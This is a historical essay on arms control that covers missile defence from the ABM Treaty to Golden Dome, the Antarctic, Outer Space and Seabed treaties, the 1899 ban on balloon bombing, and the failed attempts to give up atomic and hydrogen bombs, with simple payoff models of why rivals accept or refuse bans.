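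Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, had helped negotiate the ABM Treaty. In a speech in February 1985 he set two conditions for deploying the new defences. They had to be able to survive a direct attack, and they had to be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that adding to the defence had to be cheaper than adding the means to defeat it (a cost-exchange ratio below 1). Reagan adopted both conditions as policy later that year.

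Nitze's test turned a belief about defence into a question that engineers could try to answer. It counts only the cost of additions, so a system could be extremely expensive to start and still pass. On the 1960s figures in the previous section, a defence would fail against cheap decoys, where the ratio was about 20, and pass against large mobile missiles with one warhead each, where it was 0.23. But a defence that passed could still be overcome if, as McNamara argued, Soviet leaders would pay whatever it took. At a ratio of 0.5, they would have to spend two dollars for each American dollar, and they might well have done so.

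The treaty was an obstacle to testing such systems in space. Burr describes how the administration's lawyers strained to reinterpret it, but Americans who had negotiated the treaty rejected their reading. SDI's technologies were not mature enough to deploy, and the treaty outlasted Reagan's presidency. The Clinton administration later restored the original interpretation.

Mikhail Gorbachev feared that an American shield would force his country to build more missiles to overwhelm it, according to the History News Network's *Missile Defense is Not a Substitute for Arms Control*. The two governments had reversed their positions since 1967, when McNamara made this argument at Glassboro and Kosygin made a moral case for defence close to Reagan's. The Soviet Union then had the only ABM system under construction, but by 1983 the United States had the more promising technology. Perhaps Soviet leaders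 had learned from the American argument and Reagan had not, but in both periods the government that favoured defence was also the one ahead in it.

### Leaving the treaty

By the late 1990s American officials worried most about missiles held by much poorer states. President Clinton tried to amend the treaty to allow a defence against them, but Russia refused. On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw, which it did the following June. He argued that the treaty prevented defences against terrorists and "rogue states", and that the United States and Russia no longer needed to base their relationship on the ability to destroy each other.

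This reasoning was consistent with McNamara's, since he had also planned a light defence against China. Bush's administration deployed what the National Institute for Public Policy's *Proceedings May 2024* (2024) calls a "rudimentary" system, aimed at countries like North Korea. The American belief outlived the treaty. The United States was now legally free to build a defence against Russia too, but for more than twenty years it chose not to. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), which opposes this restraint, explains the official logic that a larger system might provoke an arms race, or lead a rival to strike first in a crisis because it feared an American attack.

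Defenders of the withdrawal say that its critics were wrong about the consequences. In 2012, a speaker in the Heritage Foundation's *The 10th Anniversary of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Withdrawal* said that "the sky most definitely did not fall", which was a fair point at the time. In 2018, however, Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, and said that Russia had developed them in response to the withdrawal. Putin may have wanted these weapons anyway, but two of them avoid the path that American interceptors cover, and it is hard to see why Russia would have paid for such strange designs if it had not been worried about missile defence.

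### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a defence of the whole country against any foreign attack from the air or space, including by Russia and China. The plan, soon renamed Golden Dome, includes interceptors in orbit. It is the first American programme since SDI to openly reject the idea that defending against a major nuclear power is pointless.

Estimates of its cost differ enormously, partly because they describe different systems.

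| Source of estimate | Cost |
|---|---|
| Trump, May 2025 | $175 billion |
| Pentagon, as of October 2026 | $185 billion |
| Congressional Budget Office | $1.2 trillion |
| American Enterprise Institute | $3.6 trillion over 20 years |

The Pentagon and budget office figures come from Bureaucracy Times' *A Missile Shield for All Americans, Subject to Classification* (2026), which also reports that officials would not say which cities the system would cover. As of October 2026, Congress had not passed the bill to fund the system for 2027. Wilkins (2026), in *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome*, reports the American Enterprise Institute's figure and the institute's warning that a nearly perfect defence could need 85,400 interceptors in space, which alone could cost up to $6 trillion.

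A defense in orbit needs many interceptors because satellites in low orbit circle the earth about every 90 minutes, and most are out of reach when a missile takes off. Solid-fuel missiles also burn out faster than liquid-fuel ones, which leaves less time to reach them. Wilkins also reports that a panel of the American Physical Society calculated that stopping one older missile could take hundreds of interceptors in orbit, and stopping one modern solid-fuel missile could take at least 1,600.

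These figures allow a rough version of Nitze's test. Suppose, very generously to the defender, that an interceptor costs $1 million to build and launch and a new enemy missile costs $100 million. If the defender has to add 1,600 interceptors to stop that missile, it spends 16 times as much as the attacker. If an older missile requires only 300, the defender still spends three times as much. The real ratio depends on where the missiles are. An attacker who launches many at once from one region forces the defender to add the full number of interceptors for each missile, but missiles launched from widely separated places can be within reach of different interceptors already in orbit.

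Most of Golden Dome's expense is in the interceptors, Albon (2025) reports in *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say*, so cheaper rockets may not change the calculation as supporters hope. *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, by the physicists Lamb and Grego (2026), is convincing about a shield against a large Russian or Chinese attack. It is less convincing about a defense against a few North Korean missiles, and the Pentagon's much lower cost estimate may well be for a system that can do little more than stop those.

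In a joint statement on 8 May 2025, Russia and China called the plan "deeply destabilizing". After Trump presented it in more detail, China urged the United States to abandon it, while the Kremlin's spokesman called it a sovereign matter for Washington. Russia and China may have reason to worry even if the shield works poorly, as the Soviet Union did with Safeguard. A government planning for retaliation has to consider that only a few of its missiles might survive a first strike, and even a poor defence might stop those. It also cannot be sure that the technology will stay poor.

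### What the treaty required

Two governments can sign a treaty like the ABM Treaty while both still see an advantage in the weapon. In the model from the first section, with *c* at 2, *v* at 0, and *b* and *d* both at 5, a state that builds a defence alone gains 3. If both build, each loses 2, and a state that abstains while its rival builds loses 5. Each would like to have the only missile defence, but both prefer a ban to a race. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the ban will hold only if each can see what the other is doing.

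The treaty's text fits this explanation better than it fits a mutual belief that defence was useless. The negotiators spent months on radars, test sites and the conversion of anti-aircraft missiles. Governments that thought cheating pointless would have had little reason for such care, and the American officials who gave up biological weapons that year did not ask for inspectors. The precautions mattered in 1983, when American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside the Soviet Union. The Soviet government admitted in 1989 that the radar violated the treaty.

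Fear of a superior American system is enough to explain why the Soviet Union signed, and no available document shows that its leaders shared McNamara's view. The Pentagon supported the treaty because Laird and Packard wanted to restrain a Soviet programme that Congress would not let them match. The belief that nationwide defence was futile is needed to explain why Smith and Rogers wanted the treaty and why so many senators refused to fund the alternative. It also helps to explain why the United States built so little after 2002, when the treaty no longer constrained it.

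## Why rivals kept weapons out of Antarctica

On 1 December 1959 twelve governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed a treaty in Washington reserving Antarctica for peaceful purposes. Both superpowers wanted missile defence for themselves, but neither had much military use for Antarctica. Each mainly objected to the other being there, so the continent's military value to them was almost entirely denial value. Beck, in *Fifty years on*, finds that its military importance came less from any plan to arm it than from "a desire to deny an advantage to a rival power bloc".

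### A remote continent and a Soviet presence

American officials saw little value in Antarctica but wanted to keep the Soviet Union out of it. In May 1957, Boggs circulated a draft policy which found that the continent had little or no economic value and that its strategic significance "appears to be remote" (*Memorandum From the Director of the National Security Council Secretariat (Boggs)*, 1957). The draft also aimed to keep control in friendly hands and to "exclude our most probable enemies". A month later, President Eisenhower doubted that the United States would need any permanent stations there after 1958, and the secretary of defense complained about the expense (State Department, *Memorandum of Discussion at the 328th Meeting of the National Security Council*, 1957).

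The officials were worried because Soviet scientists had built stations in the sector that Australia claimed. The scientists had come for the International Geophysical Year (IGY), a worldwide research programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. Australian newspapers ran the headline "Reds on the ice" and speculated about secret missile sites (Dodds 2010, *The 1959 Antarctic Treaty*). In October 1959 the *New York Times* warned that Soviet launching pads could "blackmail the entire Southern Hemisphere".

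Soviet missiles of the late 1950s could not have reached Perth or Washington from Antarctica. Mirny, the main Soviet station, is about 4,100 kilometres from Perth, and the medium-range missile that the Soviet Union brought into service in 1959 had a range of about 2,000 kilometres. The South Pole is more than 14,000 kilometres from Washington, far beyond the range of the first Soviet intercontinental missile. That missile also needed an enormous launch pad and a supply of liquid oxygen.

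American officials saw little danger that the Soviet Union would use Antarctica for military purposes. The CIA's *Soviet Reactions to Possible United States Actions on Antarctica* (1958), which the armed services' intelligence branches helped write, reported no evidence of Soviet military interest there beyond the value of the scientific data. It judged missile testing and submarine or air bases unlikely. Admiral Arleigh Burke, speaking for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that bases in Antarctica were feasible at all.

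They feared that Antarctica might become militarily useful later. The minutes of the National Security Council (1958) for 6 March record Secretary of State John Foster Dulles saying that nobody expected to use Antarctica militarily soon, but that nobody had thought much of Alaska either when the United States bought it. He was concerned with the next twenty years or more. Eisenhower added that if the Soviet Union set up a base and stayed, only force could remove it. A government that sees only a few per cent chance of an Antarctic base being useful may still want to keep its rival out if doing so is easy now and will be impossible later.

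The Joint Chiefs wanted to exclude the Soviet Union from any Antarctic organisation and to claim territory at once. Dulles agreed with both aims at first but changed his mind because the other countries would not support exclusion and an American claim would only provoke competing ones. An American base would not have removed a Soviet one, since the continent has room for both. In the first section's terms, most of the feared loss was *h*, which building in response could not reduce. The United States therefore had to offer Moscow something in return for staying unarmed, and it offered equal membership.

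The record of these discussions is unusually good. *The Return of Antarctica and the Origins and Future of Potential Conflict* (2014), which traces the policy through the declassified papers, suggests that officials may have spoken more frankly because the subject did not seem urgent.

### What is known of Soviet aims

There is less evidence on the Soviet side, and much of it is American. The CIA thought that the Soviet Union wanted scientific data, unrestricted access and a position at least equal to any other country's. The Soviet Union had five bases and was building another, a larger effort than its economic, political and direct military needs required. It had also been whaling in southern waters since 1946. Gan reports in *Red Antarctic*, a thesis based on Russian and Australian archives, that it had acquired a complete German whaling fleet as war reparations. These were reasons to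 be in Antarctica, but none of them required weapons there.

The Soviet press was also suspicious. The CIA's *Soviet Press Raises Hostile Charges Against US Operations in the Antarctic* describes two articles, from 1955 and 1957, suggesting that American research there might serve military purposes. The suspicion had some basis. *A miracle of politics and science* (Griffiths, 2009) reports that the US Navy sent 4,000 people and an aircraft carrier to Antarctica in 1946–47, under a directive to extend "potential sovereignty" over as much of the continent as practicable. In 1948 the United States proposed an international administration for Antarctica that excluded the Soviet Union, which protested in 1950.

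The American and Soviet governments probably both saw little military use for Antarctica, but neither could be sure that the other agreed. In January 1958 Robert Murphy of the State Department told the Joint Chiefs to expect an "increasingly aggressive policy" from Moscow. Gan, in *Soviet Antarctic plans after the International Geophysical Year*, finds that political and scientific views in Moscow did not necessarily coincide.

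### Quarrels among friends

Territorial disputes, as well as superpower rivalry, led to the treaty. Seven countries (Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway) claimed about three-quarters of the continent, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. In 1952 Argentine soldiers fired machine guns over the heads of a British party trying to land at Hope Bay. Neither superpower recognized any of the claims, and each reserved the right to make its own.

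John Heap, who worked on polar affairs at the British Foreign Office for nearly thirty years, thought a "fear of chaos" over territorial claims was one of the main causes of the Antarctic Treaty. He said the parties gained little from the treaty, but what they stood to lose without it made it worthwhile. This is close to denial value, except that some of the rivals were allies.

Historians disagree about how much credit the scientists deserve. Griffiths thinks the success of the IGY showed the need for a permanent arrangement. Dodds is more sceptical, noting that the claimants let foreign scientists work in their sectors partly because the commitment was for only eighteen months. He also describes British, Argentine and Chilean scientists mapping the same peninsula to strengthen their governments' claims. The IGY did show that stations from twelve countries could operate side by side, but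 it also brought the Soviet Union to Antarctica, which created much of the problem the treaty had to solve.

The southern countries, which were nearest to any fallout, did the most to secure the complete ban on nuclear explosions. Musto (2019), in *Antarctic Arms Control at 60*, credits Argentina with doing more than any other country to ban "peaceful" nuclear explosions as well as weapons tests, and writes that the American government did not want to accept limits in Antarctica that it might oppose elsewhere. The dispute was still open in November 1959. Phleger reported in *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica* that Australia and Argentina had proposed a compromise that would have allowed non-military explosions after notice and consultation. The Soviet delegation wanted to remove the exception because it would complicate inspection. Argentina, Chile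 and New Zealand also preferred a complete ban, and the final treaty contains one.

### Frozen claims and free inspection

The Antarctic Treaty covers everything south of 60 degrees south and has been in force since June 1961. It bans military bases, manoeuvres and the testing of any weapon, though soldiers and military equipment may support research. It also forbids the disposal of radioactive waste. States keep their rights on the high seas, so a nuclear-armed submarine may still pass through the Southern Ocean.

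Article IV postpones the dispute over territorial claims. No party gives up a claim or recognizes anyone else's. Nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim, and no country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. Building another station therefore doesn't strengthen a government's legal title or weaken a rival's. Soviet negotiators at first opposed any mention of claims. Griffiths credits Richard Casey, the Australian external affairs minister, with winning them over at a meeting with the Soviet deputy foreign minister in Queensland in March 1959.

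Article VII set up a more open system than any other between the superpowers. It lets the parties that run the treaty send observers to any station at any time without warning. They may also inspect ships and aircraft that are loading or unloading, and fly over any area. Each party must announce its expeditions, its stations and any military personnel in advance.

Eisenhower had expected "a very tough inspection problem". In January 1959, Moscow turned down an American invitation to exchange scientific observers, which it had at first seemed to accept. But by May the Soviet ambassador expected no major difficulty, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Soviet Embassy, Washington, May 11, 1959* (1959). The two governments had already tentatively agreed to drop any limit on the number of observers.

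Inspection posed little security risk, mainly because there was so little to reveal. Coe and Vaynman describe the danger of inspectors learning where to strike, but it hardly arose in Antarctica. An American who inspected a Soviet station there learned nothing about missile fields in Kazakhstan. Cheating would also have been hard to conceal, because a missile base would have needed heavy cargo, fuel and construction crews, all arriving by ship or aircraft, mostly during a short summer.

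For the United States, inspection was a benefit of including the Soviet Union. When Burke objected in January 1958 that Americans kept their agreements and the Soviets did not, Ambassador Paul Daniels, who led the preparatory talks, answered that under an international arrangement "we would have a better chance to observe what the Soviets are up to". Burke also pointed out that an airfield can readily be converted to military use, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958). Burke's complaint that the Soviets broke agreements was an argument for inspection, which was one of Washington's conditions for signing by the time of the conference. The State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State* also made the signatures of the Soviet Union and all seven claimants essential.

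### Bombs in orbit and on the sea floor

The superpowers later used the Antarctic Treaty as a precedent for two other uninhabited places, outer space and the seabed. Musto finds that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 copied some of the Antarctic bans almost word for word, and that officials on both sides treated the Antarctic Treaty as a model for the Seabed Treaty of 1971. But the later treaties banned less, and their inspection rights were much weaker.

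| | Antarctica (1959) | Outer space (1967) | Seabed (1971) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned | Military bases, weapons tests and all nuclear explosions | Nuclear weapons in orbit; bases and weapons tests on the Moon and other bodies | Nuclear weapons fixed to the sea floor more than 12 miles from the coast |
| Still allowed | Military support for research | Military satellites; missiles that pass through space | Submarines; listening devices on the sea floor |
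| Inspection | Any station at any time | Visits to stations on the Moon, with notice | Observation from outside, then consultation |

The two governments gave up a poor substitute for missiles they already had when they banned nuclear weapons in orbit. The earth turns 22.5 degrees during a satellite's 90-minute orbit, so successive passes cross the equator about 2,500 kilometres apart, and most of them miss any particular target by a long way. To be able to strike at any time, a government would have had to keep many bombs in orbit, where they could malfunction or fall on the wrong country. A missile launched from a silo at any time could reach the same target in about half an hour.

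For the Outer Space Treaty, the United States wanted the same unrestricted inspection as in Antarctica. The Soviet Union successfully argued that visits should be agreed in advance for safety, which is reasonable for a station on the Moon. The treaty gives no right to examine a satellite in orbit, or a rocket before launch, when an inspector could most easily find a bomb. Inspections before launch would have meant letting the other side into secret launch sites, where it could see the host's best rockets and perhaps its spy satellites. Neither government was likely to accept that to prevent something it thought improbable.

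The Soviet Union also kept an option close to the one it had given up. In the late 1960s it tested and deployed a missile that could enter a low orbit and come down before completing a full circuit, and so approach the United States from the south, where there were few warning radars. McNamara said in November 1967 that this would not break the treaty, because the warhead would not make a full orbit.

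The Soviet Union wanted a complete ban on military activity on the seabed, and the United States resisted. American negotiators argued that a ban on nuclear weapons alone would be easier to enforce and would deal with the greatest threat. They also had a network of ocean-floor microphones to protect. The US Navy was using it to track Soviet submarines, and free inspection would have exposed it. The weapon they gave up, a nuclear missile fixed to the sea floor, was inferior to the same missile on a submarine, which could move and hide.

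Inspection rights therefore shrank in both cases for much the same reason. The rockets and the listening network held many military secrets, while the Antarctic stations had few.

### Did the treaties ban only what nobody wanted?

Critics of arms control say that it succeeds only where it is not needed, and these treaties seem to prove their point. *The Eisenhower Administration and the Origins of Regional Denuclearization* finds that governments also proposed nuclear bans for Europe, outer space and the developing world during Eisenhower's presidency, but only the Antarctic ban came into existence in that time. The Arctic is just as inhospitable, but nobody has managed to extend the ban there. It lies between the superpowers, and their submarines have patrolled it for decades.

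The usual reply is that a state may want a useless weapon because it fears its rival is getting one. In the first section's example, *c* is 3, *v* is 0, *b* is 1 and *d* is 5. If *p* is the chance that the rival is secretly building, the expected payoff is −2 − *p* from building and −5*p* from abstaining. Building is therefore better once *p* exceeds one half, or a little over one tenth if *d* is 20. Inspection helps by keeping *p* low. But if *d* is 2, less than the cost of building, a state should abstain however suspicious it is, and the critics are right that it needs no treaty.

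The reply is partly right about Antarctica. No American paper from these years shows a plan for missiles there, and Burke's doubts suggest that *d* was small for weapons. But fear of the Soviet Union made officials want territory and stations that they otherwise thought hardly worth paying for. The draft policy of May 1957 set 1 January 1959 as the target date for an American claim, and said that protecting American rights would require activity "for a long time to come". Burke, who thought bases impracticable, wanted to claim every area to which the country had any legitimate title. A general suggested applying the Monroe Doctrine, the old American warning to outside powers to stay out of the Western Hemisphere, until Daniels pointed out that much of Antarctica is in the Eastern Hemisphere. The treaty stopped a scramble for territory that had already begun. It is much less certain that weapons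 would have followed, although Dodds thinks that without a treaty the continent could have become a nuclear testing ground.

Rivals had more to fear from weapons in orbit. In August 1961 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that the rockets that had carried cosmonauts could carry other loads anywhere on earth. American officials saw little use for orbital bombs, but they would have faced heavy pressure to respond if the Soviet Union had put one in orbit. The objection seems strongest for the seabed, where both sides already had submarines that served the purpose better.

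A useless weapon can become useful later. In 1924 nobody depended on satellites, but by 2024 armies and economies did, and a nuclear explosion in orbit could disable many of them at once. That year the United States accused Russia of developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon. Russia denied it, but in April vetoed a United Nations Security Council resolution that called on states to respect the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit.

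### Minerals and dual-use stations

Minerals are the most obvious thing that could change the calculation in Antarctica. The 1957 papers put their present value at almost nothing, and the CIA thought they would be very difficult to extract. In the model, a profitable oil field would raise *v*, and several countries might then want to exploit the continent.

In 1991 the treaty parties adopted an environmental protocol that bans all mineral activity except scientific research. It came into force in 1998. Daily Maverick's *Battleground Antarctica (Part Two)* reports that Russia has carried out extensive oil and gas surveys under this exception, and that its natural resource plans appear to include eventual extraction. The parties seem unable to define the line between research and prospecting. A survey doesn't prove that a government will drill, but it gives that government a better idea than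 its rivals have of what it gives up under the ban.

The mining ban will continue after 2048 unless the parties agree to replace it, and they would first need binding rules for mining. Parties can seek to change the ban more easily from that year, which people often mistake for an expiry date. Beck describes the same mistake about the treaty itself, which many commentators, including Daniels, thought would end after thirty years. 1991 was only the first year in which a party could call a review conference, and none did.

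Research stations raise a different difficulty because much of their equipment also has military uses. China opened its fifth station, Qinling, on the Ross Sea in February 2024. Antarctica is a good place for ground stations because satellites in polar orbits pass over it often. The CIA noted in 1958 that the area might be useful for monitoring reconnaissance satellites. An air force can use the weather data a dish receives, and navigation stations that guide scientists can also make missiles more accurate. The United States, Russia and China all have reasons to want such equipment there. Inspectors have the same wide right of access as in 1959, but it was designed for finding bases and missiles, and photographing a dish does not necessarily show who uses its data.

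## Weapons that rivals would not give up

The superpowers gave up bases in Antarctica and bombs in orbit after concluding that neither was of much use to them. Governments or their advisers also proposed giving up three weapons that might have proved very valuable: bombs dropped from the air in 1899, the atomic bomb in 1946 and the hydrogen bomb in 1949. In each case, some of those involved argued that the weapon offered no advantage, or none that would last. They won a five-year ban on dropping bombs from the air, but no ban on the atomic or hydrogen bomb.

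### Five years without bombs from balloons

At the Hague peace conference of 1899, Russia proposed a permanent ban on dropping explosives from balloons. It was easy to argue that balloons were then useless for bombing, because they had no engines and went where the wind took them. In *Aerial Bombardment*, a legal history of attempts to restrict air attack, Royse (1928) found that few commanders had tried bombing from balloons in 115 years of balloon flight. When the Austrians sent small balloons carrying bombs against Venice in 1849, the wind blew them back over the Austrian lines.

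Nobody at The Hague knew what the next generation of aircraft would be able to do. Captain Crozier, the American military delegate, objected that the delegates were "without experience in the use of arms whose employment we propose to prohibit forever". He proposed a five-year ban instead. Colonel Gilinsky, the Russian delegate, wanted at least ten years, but accepted five so that the vote would be unanimous.

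Crozier had some reason to expect progress. The American government had allotted $50,000 to Samuel Langley, whose steam-driven model aeroplane had flown about three-quarters of a mile in 1896. In Germany, Count Zeppelin had started to build a rigid airship. Russia was doing less well. It had refused to accept an airship it ordered from a French firm, and an Austrian engineer's metal airship had failed in St Petersburg before he built a better one in Germany. Royse suspects that Russia wanted to ban a weapon that it could not make and other countries might soon have. If so, the ban had denial value for Russia, but the evidence for this is the state of Russian aviation, not Russian documents.

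Royse argues more generally that no state has ever voluntarily given up an effective weapon to its own disadvantage. The debate of 1899 supports this, although a few delegates seem to have feared air attack. The Dutch general den Beer Poortugael, for example, foresaw balloons dropping poisonous gas on troops. Because the declaration had a time limit, the other governments could agree with such delegates by giving up a useless weapon while keeping the right to reconsider if it became useful. The declaration prohibited only the use of bombers, and only in wars between the parties, so states could still build them.

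The ban expired in September 1905, less than two years after the Wright brothers' first powered flight. Belgium proposed renewing it at the second Hague conference in 1907. *The Peace Convention*, a newspaper report from that August, recorded thirty powers in favour, five against and nine abstaining. Russia had originally proposed the ban but now voted against it, as did France, and Germany would agree only if everyone else did. Most of the great powers did not ratify the renewed declaration, which was to last until the end of a third peace conference that never met.

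Governments had turned against the ban before they knew much about what aircraft could do. According to *The Unfriendly Skies* (Worthington 2003), the US War Department rejected three offers and took five years to order an aeroplane from the Wrights, in 1908. By 1916 Zeppelins could carry five tons of bombs to London and back.

### Who would disarm first

The atomic bomb had already destroyed two cities when governments discussed giving it up, so its military value was clear. But American supporters of international control argued that their country's advantage would not last. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that in September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of American wartime science, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, came to support cooperation late in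 1945 because he had found that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviet Union.

Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, a former head of a large public power company, oversaw the first detailed plan for international control of atomic energy. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the consultants who wrote it. They thought that inspectors alone could never police national atomic industries, since the same plants could serve peaceful or military purposes, so they proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread these plants among several countries. A government that wanted a bomb would then have to seize a plant openly, which would warn everyone else.

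*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, left most of the order of steps to later negotiation. The consultants thought the order might decide whether governments accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked. They also assured American readers that the existing plants would stay in the United States throughout the transition. If the plan broke down, the country would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons", a conclusion Soviet officials could also draw.

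Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had appointed to represent the United States, presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the opposite.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What comes first | International control of uranium and thorium | A working system of control, starting with a survey of raw materials | A ban on making and using atomic weapons |
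| When the United States gives up its bombs | At a stage to be negotiated | After the control system is working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Who punishes violators | Left open | The United Nations, with no veto | Each state, under its own laws |

In his speech *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch (1946) said that a country giving up "any winning weapons" needed more than words to reassure it. The Soviet Union could have said the same about its secrets. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, pointed out that Moscow's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium. Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue with the plan. The sequence the Soviet Union proposed had the opposite defect, since the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check for a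 secret Soviet project.

Negotiators often deal with such mistrust by dividing an exchange, such as a handover of bombs, into small steps, so that each side risks little at a time and can stop if the other cheats. This is difficult when one side is giving up information, because a government cannot take back a map of its mines and factories. The Soviet Union also had reason to worry about how the United States would use such a map. Several American generals and writers favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and Zaidi and Dafoe think that knowing more about where the plants were would have made an attack more likely.

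Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, which let any of the five great powers block punishment by the United Nations. Wallace thought this pointless because, if a country broke the treaty, the others could act without the United Nations, even by going to war. Seventeen days after Baruch's speech, while the talks continued, the United States held its first atomic test since the war, according to Atomic Archive's *The Beginnings of the Cold War*.

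The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes papers from Stalin's files that show the Soviet government adjusting its public position. In October 1946 the physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, warned that the country looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. The next month Stalin approved a proposal for inspection bodies under the Security Council, where he would keep his veto. But in August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb, and nothing in these papers suggests that he considered stopping it. In December 1946 ten members of the United Nations commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the plan from taking effect.

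Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". If he was right, Stalin's refusal was enough to defeat the plan, whatever the order of its steps. Zaidi and Dafoe also conclude that the plan faced too many obstacles for better diplomacy to have saved it, though they had much less historical work on the Soviet side to draw on.

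Many American officials also had little wish to succeed, because they expected their monopoly to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked both the industry and the high-grade uranium to build a bomb soon. It tested one in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Bush and Conant had been right that the monopoly would be short, but in 1946 nobody in Washington knew enough about the Soviet programme to prove it.

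### The case against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test led some American scientists and officials to call for a hydrogen bomb, or "Super". Existing bombs split heavy atoms such as uranium. The new one would use such an explosion to fuse light atoms and release far more energy. The Atomic Energy Commission, which made the country's nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort.

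The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October and unanimously opposed an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb. It gave a determined programme a better than even chance of success within five years, but warned that only full-scale tests could show whether a design worked. Once a design worked, its makers could increase its power almost without limit by adding cheap fuel.

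The six members who signed the majority opinion wanted an unconditional promise never to build the weapon. They feared that the radioactivity from even a few such bombs might have global effects, and they thought the danger to mankind outweighed any military advantage. They did not expect an American programme to deter a Soviet one. If the Soviet Union attacked with a hydrogen bomb, they wrote, reprisals with America's existing atomic bombs would be "comparably effective".

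This last claim makes sense only because few targets are as large as the area a hydrogen bomb could destroy. The area that a blast destroys grows roughly as the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb 1,000 times as powerful destroys about 100 times the area, the upper figure the committee gave. A single hydrogen bomb of the largest size considered could therefore devastate about as much ground as 100 atomic bombs, and the United States had more than 100 in 1949. But a country that can already destroy its enemy's main cities gains little from destroying the countryside around them. The committee also wanted the stock to grow, and recommended studying how to produce more material for ordinary atomic bombs.

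Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, the other two members present, called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted to invite other countries to join the promise. They thought such a pledge could work even without inspectors, because other countries would probably detect a test from a distance. The committee's technical findings supported them. If nobody could trust a hydrogen bomb without testing it, a ban on tests would nearly be a ban on the weapon. But a government could still gain a head start by preparing in secret until its first test.

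### What persuaded Truman

Supporters of the bomb started from the committee's admission that the Soviet Union might build one whatever the United States did. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon. They also expected other governments to see an American refusal to build it as a first step towards giving up all atomic weapons. Lewis Strauss, one of the atomic energy commissioners, wrote to Truman that a government of atheists was unlikely to hold back on moral grounds.

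Recent events helped the supporters. York recalls in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that Westerners commonly saw the Soviet blockade of Berlin and the Communist victory in China as parts of a single advance. On 31 January 1950 Truman met Acheson, now secretary of state; Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense; and Lilienthal, who had doubts about going ahead. By the usual account, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and decided within minutes.

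Truman's advisers had recommended first finding out whether the weapon was feasible and leaving the question of production for later. This made the decision easier, because Truman did not have to believe that the bomb would work. Seven months later the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos still could not tell whether any hydrogen bomb was "feasible or economically sensible", according to its *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950). In 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design that would work, and Oppenheimer dropped his opposition, largely because he now thought a Soviet hydrogen bomb inevitable, as Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* explains. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952.

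### How Stalin would have read American restraint

Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a prominent dissident, thought the Soviet Union would have built the weapon even if the United States had refused to. He wrote in his memoirs, published in 1990, that Stalin and his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, already understood what it could do. He thought they would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of stupidity or weakness, and would have gone ahead either way, to avoid the trap or to exploit the mistake.

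The dates support Sakharov. In June 1948, more than a year before the American committee met, the Soviet government assigned Sakharov's teacher, Igor Tamm, to work on a hydrogen bomb, and Sakharov joined his group, according to AIP's *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, had passed on information about American research so detailed that Soviet leaders took it as proof of an intensive American effort, according to Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*. In fact, American work on the Super went slowly from 1946 to 1949, according to the Nuclear Museum, so Soviet leaders thought they were in a race before the United States had decided to enter one.

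Sakharov was a well-placed observer, but as a junior scientist in 1950 he took no part in Stalin's decisions. His judgment also mainly concerns what would have happened if the United States alone had held back. Some historians think Washington should at least have proposed a joint ban. McGeorge Bundy argued in *Danger and Survival* (1988) that a ban on testing hydrogen bombs was worth trying before the first American test in 1952. He had been secretary to a government panel, led by Oppenheimer, that discussed the idea at the time. Stalin might well have refused, but asking would have risked little, and he died four months after the American test.

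York, who had directed a nuclear weapons laboratory, tried to work out what would have happened if the United States had delayed its full hydrogen bomb programme. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion but was probably no more powerful than the largest American atomic bomb. It tested a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955. If the full American programme had started only after the first of these tests and had taken as long as the real one, the United States would have tested its own hydrogen bomb in April 1956, about five months after the Soviet Union. In the meantime, it would have had a large stock of powerful atomic bombs.

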